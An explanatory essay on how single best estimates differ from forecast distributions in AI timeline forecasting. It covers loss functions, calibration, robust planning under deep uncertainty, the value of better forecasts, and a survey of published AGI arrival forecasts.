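# Best estimates and the spread of outcomes in AI forecasting and planning

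## What does a single best estimate leave out?

A point forecast gives a single value for an uncertain quantity, such as 2035 for the year AI will match human experts, or 80% for the score next year's model will get on a certain test. A forecast distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Statisticians mostly prefer distributions. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be probabilistic, but acknowledges that reporting rules, markets, ease of communication and tradition sustain the demand for single numbers. There is the same demand in AI forecasting, because a year is easier to fit in a headline than a probability distribution.

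An invented example shows what gets lost. Suppose a forecaster considers seven possible arrival years for some AI milestone and gives them these probabilities:

| Arrival year | Probability | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 15% | 25% |
| 2032 | 20% | 45% |
| 2035 | 15% | 60% |
| 2040 | 15% | 75% |
| 2047 | 15% | 90% |
| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The percentiles can be read from the right-hand column. A percentile is the value at or below which a given share of the probability falls. Here the 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2047, and the range between them is the 80% interval. There is a one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes by the end of 2028 and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2047. The width of a distribution is called its spread. This distribution has a wide spread and a long tail to the right.

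The forecaster could give any of three years as her best estimate. The mode, the most likely single year, is 2032. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2035. The mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is 2040. All three summarize the same beliefs, but they span eight years. They would coincide in a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, but hers has a long tail. If she moved the last 10% of the probability from 2080 to 2180, the mean would rise to 2050 while the mode and the median stayed the same. If she moved that 10% to "never", the distribution would have no mean.

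### "Best" depends on what a mistake costs

To choose among the three, the forecaster needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error. The next table shows the average penalty for four candidate answers under four loss functions, using the same distribution.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average error in years | Chance of naming the exact year | Average cost if each year of being caught out counts four times |
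|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 313.3 | 10.4 | 15% | **11.0** |
| 2032 | 277.3 | 9.4 | **20%** | 11.5 |
| 2035 | 238.3 | **9.1** | 15% | 15.25 |
| 2040 | **213.3** | 10.1 | 15% | 25.25 |

A different estimate does best in each column. Under squared error, the penalty is 4 for a two-year miss and 1,600 for a forty-year miss, so the far tail dominates and the mean does best. Under absolute error, each additional year of a miss adds the same penalty. Moving the forecast one year later therefore reduces the penalty for outcomes beyond it and increases the penalty by the same amount for the rest, so the expected penalty is lowest at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. If only hitting the exact year is rewarded, the mode does best.

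The last column matters most to planners. Suppose each year by which the milestone precedes the forecast causes a loss of *L*, because people are caught unprepared, and each year by which it follows the forecast causes a loss of *E*, because they prepared too soon. Moving the forecast a year later adds *L* if the milestone has already arrived and saves *E* if it hasn't. The best forecast is the year when the expected added loss equals the expected saving, which happens when the chance of arrival has reached *E* / (*E* + *L*). If *L* is four times *E*, that chance is one fifth, so the best forecast is the 20th percentile, which is 2030 in the invented distribution. A forecaster who reports 2030 for this reason has the same beliefs about timing as a colleague who reports 2040, but weighs the two kinds of error differently.

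Gneiting states these results in general form and corrects the usual claim that the mode is the best forecast under a hit-or-miss rule. For a continuous quantity, such a rule needs a tolerance, because nobody rewards only forecasts that are exactly right. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the most likely interval of the width the tolerance allows. In the example, if any forecast within two years of the outcome counts as a hit, a forecast of 2030 has a 45% chance of success, compared with 35% for the mode, 2032.

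His main evidence that this confusion does harm is a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician who knows the process that generates the prices always reports the true mean. An optimist says 5 every day and a pessimist says 0.05, and neither looks at the data. The statistician wins easily by squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beats her by absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. When the score is the error as a percentage of the actual price, the pessimist wins by a factor of about eighteen, and when it is the error relative to the forecast, the optimist comes first. The statistician loses on three of the four scores because nobody told her which one would be used. If she knew it would be absolute error, she would report the median, which is about 45% of the mean in this skewed setting, and her average error would fall to 0.86.

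People often ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed this in surveys of professional forecasters and noted that some may report means, others medians or modes, and others a percentile chosen because errors in one direction are worse for them than errors in the other. He also cites US Census Bureau plans to judge its population estimates by both squared error and percentage error, and says it is impossible to minimise both at once because they reward different summaries. He recommends announcing the scoring rule beforehand or asking for a named feature of the distribution, such as the median. Following this advice takes little effort and would make much discussion of AI timelines clearer.

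Real AI forecasts have the same lopsided shape as the example. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes one by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with its peak in 2028, its median in 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years" because almost everyone would hear "between three and five years". He also suspects that some disputes about dates come from people describing different parts of one distribution. In the invented table, for example, one person could point to the 25% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, which is alarming if the stakes are high, while another could point out that it will more likely than not come after 2032, and both would be right.

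### Calibration and sharpness

A distribution can be wrong too, and forecasters judge it by its calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance will happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the distribution is. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that sharpness is a property of the forecast alone, so forecasters can measure it before the outcome is known, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes.

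*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points out that a forecast with no spread is perfectly sharp but can still be far from the outcome. Similarly, someone who says a milestone will certainly arrive between 2031 and 2033 has made a sharp forecast, but it will be far off if the milestone arrives in 2040.

The opposite failing, vagueness, is harder to spot. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares two weather forecasters. One uses only long-run averages for the time of year, and the other feeds today's measurements into a perfect physical model of the atmosphere. Both are equally well calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors on Saturday, because its forecasts contain more information. A vague forecast of AI can likewise be well calibrated and nearly useless, so good calibration doesn't prove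 that a forecaster has insight.

The usual rule, which Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007, is that a forecast should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone accepts sharpness as a further test once a forecast is calibrated. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* observes that a biased but sharp forecast can have a smaller squared error than the long-run average. In that case, it makes sense to correct the bias and keep the information. A more basic difficulty for AI is that calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, and a milestone such as human-level AI arrives once.

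### When people do not agree on the probabilities

The analysis so far has taken the forecaster's probabilities as given, which is reasonable in some fields. A life insurer has death records for millions of people, so two competent actuaries will produce much the same mortality table. When everyone accepts the probabilities, a planner can average each plan's cost over all the outcomes, as in the table above for four forecasts, and pick the plan with the lowest average cost.

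This breaks down under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or be able to agree on: the right model of how the system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough to make the uncertainty deep. A wide distribution alone is not enough, since a fair lottery has a very wide spread of outcomes and nobody disputes the odds. The date of advanced AI looks different because informed people disagree about the odds and about what drives progress.

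*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a policy finding that depended on a single assumption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers in the United States stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent that uncertainty, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND's analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money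 over a wide range of them. The agencies' estimate of compensation was at one extreme of the possible range, and almost any other value would have reversed their finding. This is RAND's account of its own work, not an independent assessment.

### What is supposed to arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold. People seldom mean the same threshold, which adds uncertainty that a distribution over years doesn't show.

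Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it more precisely as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its command of each. It proposes measuring this with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people, organised by a standard theory of human cognitive abilities. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this approach gave the systems of 2024 and 2025 a jagged profile, with high scores on knowledge and severe deficits in foundations such as storing long-term memories. Those systems did not qualify as AGI because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. The same paper calls the standard of comparison admirably specific but notes that the definition doesn't settle whether doing well when prompted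 is enough.

Other researchers reject this approach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, so matching it would not make an AI general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a looser definition, that AGI should manage pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. The paper raises a related objection, that this definition leaves out physical tasks such as moving around.

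Transformative AI is defined by its effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels and reserves the highest, "radically transformative", for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. In Forethought's essay, Ord offers more concrete markers, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers transformative AI as a threshold because it is the one that disrupts plans.

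A system with a poor long-term memory might fail the psychologists' tests for AGI and still double the rate of technological progress, so two accurate forecasters who use different thresholds could name years far apart. Even after AGI arrives, it may be unclear when it did. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can sensibly plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot name the step at which they entered. A forecast of AI is therefore incomplete unless it defines what it is forecasting, however carefully the forecaster has stated her percentiles.

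### Two ways to spend the effort

A planner who faces such a forecast can improve the estimate and then choose the plan that suits it best, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". Or she can look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across the spread.

One strength of predict-then-act is that a plan made for a known date wastes no effort on futures that don't happen. Lempert and colleagues favour the alternative, but they accept that predict-then-act works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When predictions aren't, they expect the parties either to argue over the projections and do nothing, or to settle on one, act with too much confidence, and find that their solution fails in the future that occurs.

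Robust planning starts from the decision. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, an earlier RAND book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, replaces the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of which actions today fit our long-term interests. But a plan that is tolerable in every future may not be the best plan in any of them. Someone must also decide which futures to test, and a planner who insists on covering every remote possibility can spend her budget preparing for events that never happen. Methods for choosing robust plans without trusted probabilities differ in how they handle these problems.

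The two strategies compete for money, time and attention. A ministry with three analysts has to divide their time between estimating whether the milestone is more likely in 2032 or 2035 and planning what it would do if the milestone came in 2028 or in 2047. Public attention is also limited. Forethought's essay describes a debate in which people join the short-timelines or long-timelines camp and celebrate whenever new evidence favours their side, which leaves less room for discussing what to do in either case.

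Forecasting research can still help robust planners, who need a sound view of the range as much as anyone, because it can improve the whole distribution and not only the best estimate. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) cites a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both make ideal use of what they know, the better-informed forecast is preferable. This holds whether the task is to report a mean, a median or some other percentile, under any scoring rule suited to that task. Ideal use is a demanding condition, and people do misuse information. Still, the result means that better evidence about AI progress helps both planners who fear early arrival and those who fear late arrival.

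Studying the spread of outcomes can also show which estimates are worth refining. In the terrorism insurance study, whether the guarantee saved money depended mostly on just two of the 17 uncertain quantities: the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. An analyst who knows this can stop refining most of the rest. Better research can also widen a forecast. A forecaster who learns that the trend she relied on rests on faulty measurements should report a wider distribution, which will be a better forecast than her earlier one.

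## When is a better estimate worth more than a plan that copes with the spread?

A ministry dividing its analysts between forecasting and robust planning can compare the two by how much each would add to the expected value of the plan it chooses. Expected value, the usual measure, is a plan's payoff averaged over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

### Four plans and three possible dates

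The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the ministry thinks advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, a 40% chance of arriving in a middle period and a 35% chance of arriving late. The ministry can afford one of four plans. Fast puts all the money into emergency measures that work within two years. Middle builds a regulator, which needs several years to become competent. Slow trains students and funds basic research. Mixed does some of each. The table gives the payoffs in points of benefit.

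| Plan | Early (25%) | Middle period (40%) | Late (35%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.80 |
| Middle | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6.10 |
| Slow | 0 | 2 | 12 | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 7 | **6.75** |

AI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of the early period and a 65% chance of arriving by the end of the middle period, so the median falls in the middle period. A ministry that plans on the median chooses Middle and expects 10 points. On average it will get 6.10, because Middle earns nothing if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. A ministry that averages each plan's points over the whole distribution chooses Mixed, which averages 0.65 points more.

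Mixed is not the best plan for any of the three periods, so a ministry that predicts a period and picks the best plan for that period will never choose Mixed.

Operations researchers call the gain of 0.65 the value of the stochastic solution, a term that goes back to Birge's *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (1982). "Stochastic" here means that the planner takes chance into account. The textbook version compares the stochastic plan with one designed for the mean of each uncertain quantity. However, *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, an online text on this kind of planning, allows any single reference scenario, and people who plan for AI usually quote medians. The gain can never be negative, because a planner who looks at the whole distribution can still choose Middle if it has the highest average. But the gain can be very small, and then planning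 on expected values might be a good choice, as *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) notes.

### What better forecasts would add

Suppose the ministry could learn the arrival period before choosing. It would pick Fast, Middle or Slow to match, and its expected value would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 12 = 10.70, which is 3.95 more than Mixed offers. This difference is the expected value of perfect information, which *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) describes as the most anyone should spend on gathering information. It can't be negative, because a planner who knows the outcome can always choose the plan she would have chosen without knowing it. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) gives a short proof.

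Real research gives much less than perfect foresight. Suppose it gives the ministry an alarm that tells early arrival from later arrival with 80% accuracy. AI arrives early in 25 of 100 possible futures, and the alarm rings in 20 of those. It also rings falsely in 15 of the other 75. If it rings, the chance of early arrival is 20 out of 35, or 57%, and Fast becomes the best plan. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 5 out of 65, or 8%, and Middle becomes the best plan. The expected value with the alarm is 7.34, a gain of 0.59.

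Less accurate alarms are worth much less:

| Accuracy of the alarm | Chance of early arrival if it rings | Chance if it stays silent | Best plan in each case | Gain over Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 18% | Mixed, Mixed | 0 |
| 70% | 44% | 13% | Mixed, Middle | 0.15 |
| 80% | 57% | 8% | Fast, Middle | 0.59 |
| 90% | 75% | 4% | Fast, Middle | 1.22 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Fast, Middle | 1.85 |

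A forecaster who hears the 60% alarm should change her probabilities, but she would choose Mixed either way, so the alarm is worth nothing to her as a planner. An alarm has to be about 64% accurate before it has any value to her. Even a perfect alarm gains less than half of the 3.95 points, because it doesn't distinguish the middle period from the late one. All these figures assume that the alarm sounds before the ministry commits its money.

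Good information and good hedging partly replace each other, so a planner who copes badly with the spread gains more from narrowing it. The ministry that plans on the median gains 1.24 points from the 80% alarm, about twice as much as the ministry that started with Mixed. Both ministries make the same choices once they have the alarm, because the median moves to the early period when it rings and stays in the middle period when it doesn't. The ministry that plans on the median could have gained 0.65 of those points without the alarm, by using the probabilities it already had.

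### Break-even probabilities

The ministry can work out in advance which changes in its probability estimates would change its choice of plan. A break-even probability is the probability at which two plans are equally good, so the better choice changes when the estimate crosses it.

Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, and keep the ratio of middle to late arrival fixed at 40 to 35. If AI doesn't arrive early, Middle is then worth 8.13 on average, Mixed 7 and Fast 3.07. The expected values are:

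- Middle: 8.13 × (1 − *p*)
- Mixed: 6*p* + 7 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 7 − *p*
- Fast: 10*p* + 3.07 × (1 − *p*)

Mixed is the best plan when *p* is between about 16%, where it is worth the same as Middle, and about 50%, where it is worth the same as Fast. Slow is never best at this ratio, because it is worth 6.67 if AI doesn't arrive early and nothing if it does.

A research programme that raises the estimated chance of early arrival from 25% to 35% therefore doesn't change what the ministry should do. The same ten-point increase would be valuable to a ministry that started at 45%, because 55% is above the break-even point for switching to Fast. If the chance of early arrival stays at 25%, Mixed remains best as long as the chance of late arrival is between about 19% and 52%.

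In general, research into a forecast is worth paying for if it has a reasonable chance of moving the planner's estimate across a break-even probability, and if the plans on either side differ enough in value to cover the cost of the research. To estimate what the research is worth, the planner lists the possible findings, works out how much better the best plan after each finding would be than the plan she would otherwise have followed, and averages those improvements, weighted by the probability of each finding. A finding that would not change her plan counts as zero improvement.

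The rule applies to the payoffs too, and in this example the choice of plan is more sensitive to errors in the payoffs than to errors in the arrival dates. If the ministry has overestimated Mixed by 10%, the true expected value of Mixed is 6.08 and Middle is slightly better. The chance of early arrival would have to drop by nine percentage points to have the same effect. An analyst with a free month might do better to check whether the mixed plan works as well as the ministry expects than to study arrival dates.

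### Wide spreads don't always make forecasts valuable

A forecast can be worth little even when the spread of outcomes is wide. *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022) uses ten scenarios for commodity demand, and even with perfect foresight the yearly cost ranges from $286 million to $2,336 million. A plan built for average demand costs $1,246 million a year on average, while a plan built for all ten scenarios costs $1,225 million, a saving of $21 million. Knowing the demand in advance would save only $4 million more. Presumably much the same infrastructure suits most levels of demand, so planners who knew the demand could predict their costs but would build nearly the same things and save little.

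In a standard textbook problem, a farmer would gain about six times as much from knowing his crop yields in advance as from planning for their spread. He has to divide his land among crops before he knows whether yields will be average, 20% below or 20% above, each with a probability of one third. In *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, planting for average yields brings in $107,240 on average, and planting for the whole distribution brings in $108,390, a gain of $1,150. Knowing the yields in advance would raise the average to $115,406, a further gain of $7,016.

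Both figures depend on the scenarios the analyst chose, and the same text says she should ideally check them against a different set. This is a serious limitation for AI, where three broad periods represent decades of possible dates and the payoffs are guesses. The method is still useful because people who use it have to say which decision a forecast is supposed to change.

### When a single number is enough

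In some problems a planner can ignore the spread and lose nothing. Suppose her loss is the square of the gap between the date she prepares for and the date AI arrives. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = (chosen date − mean date)² + variance

The variance measures the spread, and her choice doesn't affect it, so she should prepare for the mean date however wide the distribution is. In the earlier invented distribution of arrival years, 2035 is five years from the mean, so the average squared error is 25 higher for 2035 than for the mean.

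This property is called certainty equivalence, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. It also holds for some plans that unfold over several periods. Simon studied such plans, and *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the best first step is the same as if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean.

Hansen and Sargent (2004) set out those conditions in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. The objective must be quadratic, like the squared loss above. The equations that link today's situation and actions to tomorrow's must be linear. The random shocks must follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the planner must know the model except for those shocks. She can then solve the problem as if she knew the future and insert her best forecasts into the solution. Uncertainty still makes her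 worse off, but it doesn't change what she should do.

Planning for AI meets few of these conditions. A ministry often has to choose between quite different programmes, and a safety measure that is one year late may be worthless. Forecasters also disagree about the model itself. *Certainty equivalence*, an online set of notes, shows how badly acting on the mean can turn out. In one of its examples, an uncertain quantity equals −1 with a probability of, say, 99% and +99 otherwise, so its mean is zero, a value it never takes. The planner has two possible actions. The one that looks better when the quantity is assumed to equal its mean gives an average loss of 2.96, while the other gives a loss of 1.

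Certainty equivalence also fails when the planner is unsure how well her own measures work. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains this using the work of the economist William Brainard. Under the usual assumptions, a central bank that is unsure about coming economic shocks can set interest rates as if the average shock were certain. But if it is unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy, a larger rate change brings a larger risk, and in Brainard's model the bank should change rates less.

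Uncertainty about a policy's effect can change the right amount of effort even when the average effect stays the same. Suppose a ministry wants to close a gap of 10 points, and each unit of effort closes 1 point on average. If the ministry is sure of that effect, it should use 10 units. If the effect has a standard deviation (its typical variation) of half a point, 8 units minimise the average squared gap, and if the standard deviation is a full point, 5 units do. More uncertainty doesn't always call for more caution, however. The Australian paper cites work by Onatski and Stock in which the possibility that policy has almost no effect leads to a more aggressive response.

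### The percentile rule

A single number other than the median is enough when the planner only has to choose a date by which to be ready, and each year she is late adds a fixed amount of harm, as does each year she is early. That number is a percentile set by the ratio of the two amounts. The same rule gave 2030 in the earlier distribution of arrival years, where being late counted four times as much as being early. If a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, she should prepare for the 10th percentile, which in that distribution is 2028, seven years before the median.

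Shops use the same logic to decide how much stock to buy. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop pays $55 each for Christmas ornaments, sells them for $80 before Christmas and gets $40 for any left over. Each unsold ornament costs the shop $15 and each missed sale costs it $25, so another ornament is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5%. The chance of selling a sixth ornament is 80%, a seventh 55% and an eighth 25%, so the shop should order seven.

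Gneiting gives a more general form of the rule, in which the penalty for an error can follow any increasing scale of time, provided the same scale applies to both kinds of error. Someone who thinks the difference between 5 and 10 years matters as much as the difference between 10 and 20 can measure her errors on that scale and still use the 10th percentile. If she were using the mean, the change of scale could change her estimate.

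A change in the median date, the subject of much of the debate about timelines, may not affect what a planner should do. Suppose new evidence moves the median from 2035 to 2040 but leaves the 10th percentile at 2028. A planner who considers being late nine times as bad as being early should ignore the change, because she should prepare for the 10th percentile. She would get more from a study of what could bring AI within two or three years, even if it didn't improve her estimate of the median. She also has to defend the nine-to-one ratio, because if being late and being early were equally bad, she should prepare for the median. The worse she considers being late, the earlier the date she should prepare for. If she sets no limit on how bad it could be, she is close to planning for the worst case.

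The rule couldn't have picked Mixed in the four-plan example, because it only chooses a date and the ministry's plans differ in more than timing.

### Why the average input does not give the average result

A point forecast can mislead even someone who only wants to know how well one plan will do. By Jensen's inequality, the average result is at least as large as the result at the average input if a graph of the result against the uncertain input curves upward, and at most as large if it curves downward. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the graph is a straight line.

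*Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) models how to protect 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas from floods. In the model, an agency pays for measures such as floodwalls before it knows which flood will come. Damage depends on how far the water rises above each facility's level of protection, and any facility that floods must evacuate its patients. In an invented example, a hospital with a four-foot wall faces either no flood or an eight-foot flood, with equal probability. The water has a 50% chance of rising four feet above the wall, so the average excess is two feet. An agency that planned for the average flood, which is four feet deep, would expect no damage because the wall would just hold it back.

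Exponential growth has the same kind of curve. Suppose some measure of AI capability is equally likely to double once or three times next year. The average is two doublings, which would multiply the measure by four. But the two possible outcomes multiply it by two or by eight, and the average of those is five.

Planning around the average arrival time of AI can make a slow project look worse than it is. Suppose a training scheme takes six years to produce its first researchers, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or 14. The average arrival time is 8 years, which would leave two years of useful work. But the scheme produces nothing in one case and eight years of work in the other, for an average of four. Treating the median as a deadline is a worse version of this mistake, because it counts all benefits after the median as zero although half of the probability lies there. Using the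 average arrival time makes a plan with diminishing returns look better than it is. If the benefit of preparation grows with the square root of the time available, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 1 year or 9, the average benefit is 2, but the benefit calculated from the average arrival time of 5 years is 2.24.

Curvature affects the choice of plan only when it affects some plans more than others. With squared loss, which is curved, the spread adds the same amount to the average loss at every date, so the ranking of dates stays the same. The spread affects the four plans unequally. In the median outcome Middle yields 10, which is 3.90 more than its expected value, while Mixed yields 7, which is only 0.25 more than its expected value. Ranking by the median outcome therefore puts Middle above Mixed, although Mixed has the higher expected value.

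### Is timeline research overrated?

Miles Brundage, who was then working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that people concerned about AI were probably spending too much effort on timelines. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk exchange ideas. He estimated that people had already spent at least dozens of person-years on timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He thought the work had diminishing returns, but he didn't want it to stop.

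His main argument is that most of the right actions don't depend on when AGI arrives. He grants that the best plan for AGI in one year would differ from the best plan for AGI in a hundred. But he thinks the same work is needed across a more reasonable range of dates, including better risk assessment, serious regulation, basic safety research and competent people in companies and governments. In terms of the invented example, he believes current probabilities are well inside the range where Mixed is best.

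He also doubts that even good forecasts help much. He and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but it didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to analyse each system as it appeared, and in his opinion nobody could have anticipated some of the risks. This is more worrying for forecasters than the claim about break-even points, because the forecast was accurate and still left out the details people needed.

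He also thinks that forecasters had already done their most useful work by showing that AGI this century was plausible. One commenter, who otherwise disagreed with parts of the post, cared about the difference between a 1% chance of AGI by 2050 and a chance of 10% or more, but much less about the difference between one third and two thirds. That makes sense if the stakes are so high that preparing is worthwhile above, say, 5%, because only the move from 1% to 10% crosses that threshold. Another commenter asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. That difference matters because two people who held those views would agree that they should prepare but probably disagree about how.

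Several replies gave examples of decisions that change with timelines. A technical researcher wrote that with 5 years left he would scale up the best existing safety methods, with 10 he would look for new concepts, and with 20 he would put more into building up the field. He thought the importance of the time left is roughly logarithmic, so the difference between 5 and 10 years matters much more than the difference between 20 and 25. He guessed that better timeline estimates would help between a quarter and half of AI safety researchers choose their problems. Another commenter said that about once a week, questions about careers and community-building depended on timelines. A third pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its importance if the median forecast for AGI is 20 years, because AGI will more likely than not arrive first.

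One commenter replied that if a measure helps only when powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that arrival justifies spending twice as much on the measure. When a budget can be any size, the right amount changes with every change in the probability, so there is no range like the one between 16% and 50% where the best choice stays the same.

A rough calculation supports the commenter, but it also partly supports Brundage. If each doubling of a budget adds the same benefit, then with a suitable choice of scale the best budget is £100 million multiplied by the probability of early arrival. If the true probability is 35% and the planner believes 25%, she spends £25 million when she should spend £35 million. The extra £10 million would have bought £11.8 million of expected benefit, so her mistake costs her £1.8 million. If she believes 10% and the truth is 20%, the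 mistake costs £3.9 million on a programme that should have had a budget of £20 million. Even when every decision depends on the probability, an error in it is therefore expensive only if it is large in proportion to the true value. When Brundage asked for real examples, the commenter mentioned funding a leading AI lab, chip production, political spending, and biosecurity projects that compete with AI for the same money. Brundage replied that if he were rewriting the post he would probably mention the funding of a lab as a prominent counterexample.

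The commenters also disagreed with Brundage about which actions are safe bets. One thought that most efforts to place well-intentioned people at AI companies had probably done harm, and another expected early regulation to misfire. Brundage conceded that he should have separated actions he considers good regardless of timelines from actions that every reasonable person would support, whatever timelines they expect. The distinction matters for the whole argument because a plan that doesn't depend on timelines can still be bad.

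Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further than Brundage and say that if each new forecast changes what someone should do, her plan is probably too fragile. This is good advice for people who change projects whenever a new model comes out, but it goes too far as a general principle. A fifth plan for the ministry that scored 5 points in every period would do equally well whenever AI arrived, but it would be worth less than Middle, which fails completely if AI arrives early.

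None of this is strong evidence. Brundage relies mainly on his own experience in policy, and he calls that argument the most "hand-wavy" of his six. The replies come from people who chose to comment, and they mostly describe decisions that would change, without recording whether the changes turned out well. Among the things Brundage had said would change his mind were several historical cases in which timeline research led people to make sensible changes to their plans that existing evidence couldn't already have justified, but the thread doesn't provide them.

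His argument has probably weakened with time. The researcher who thought in logarithms gave AGI less than a 10% chance within ten years. Forecasts like Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030, put much more probability on the next few years, and by that researcher's reasoning a few years make the most difference when arrival is close. Even so, most individual updates are small. If each year around the end of the early period has a 4% chance of arrival, news that moves every date two years earlier raises the ministry's chance of early arrival from 25% to 33%, and Mixed is still its best plan.

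## How wide are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

Break-even probabilities are useful only to a planner who has a distribution to compare them with. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people usually count among those who expect advanced AI early, has published his in unusual detail. The version in Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought is about AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any cognitive task. This is the lopsided forecast mentioned earlier. Its most likely single year is 2028, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

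Ord also divides this distribution by US presidential term:

| Arrival during | Probability |
|---|---|
| The current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears the forecast and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when advanced AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six terms away. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a pretty good summary.

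Ord's own distribution is wider. He predicts when transformative AI will arrive, which for this forecast means AI that could take over the world and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after the essay, or about 2029 to 2126. He gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

Most of the other forecasts in the essay also peak early and have a long right tail. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, is very broad. In the research group Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80% interval is at least 50 years wide. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is an exception. In early 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and that systems amounting to a "country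 of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030.

The newest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, date from mid-2026. They include a narrower milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone at mid-2028.

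| Forecaster and date | What is supposed to arrive | Median | Other points on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | |
| Halstead, mid-2026 | Automated Coder, if progress is as fast as technically feasible | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10% by 2027, 90% some time after 2050 |
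| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 10% by about 2029, 90% by about 2126 |
| Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |

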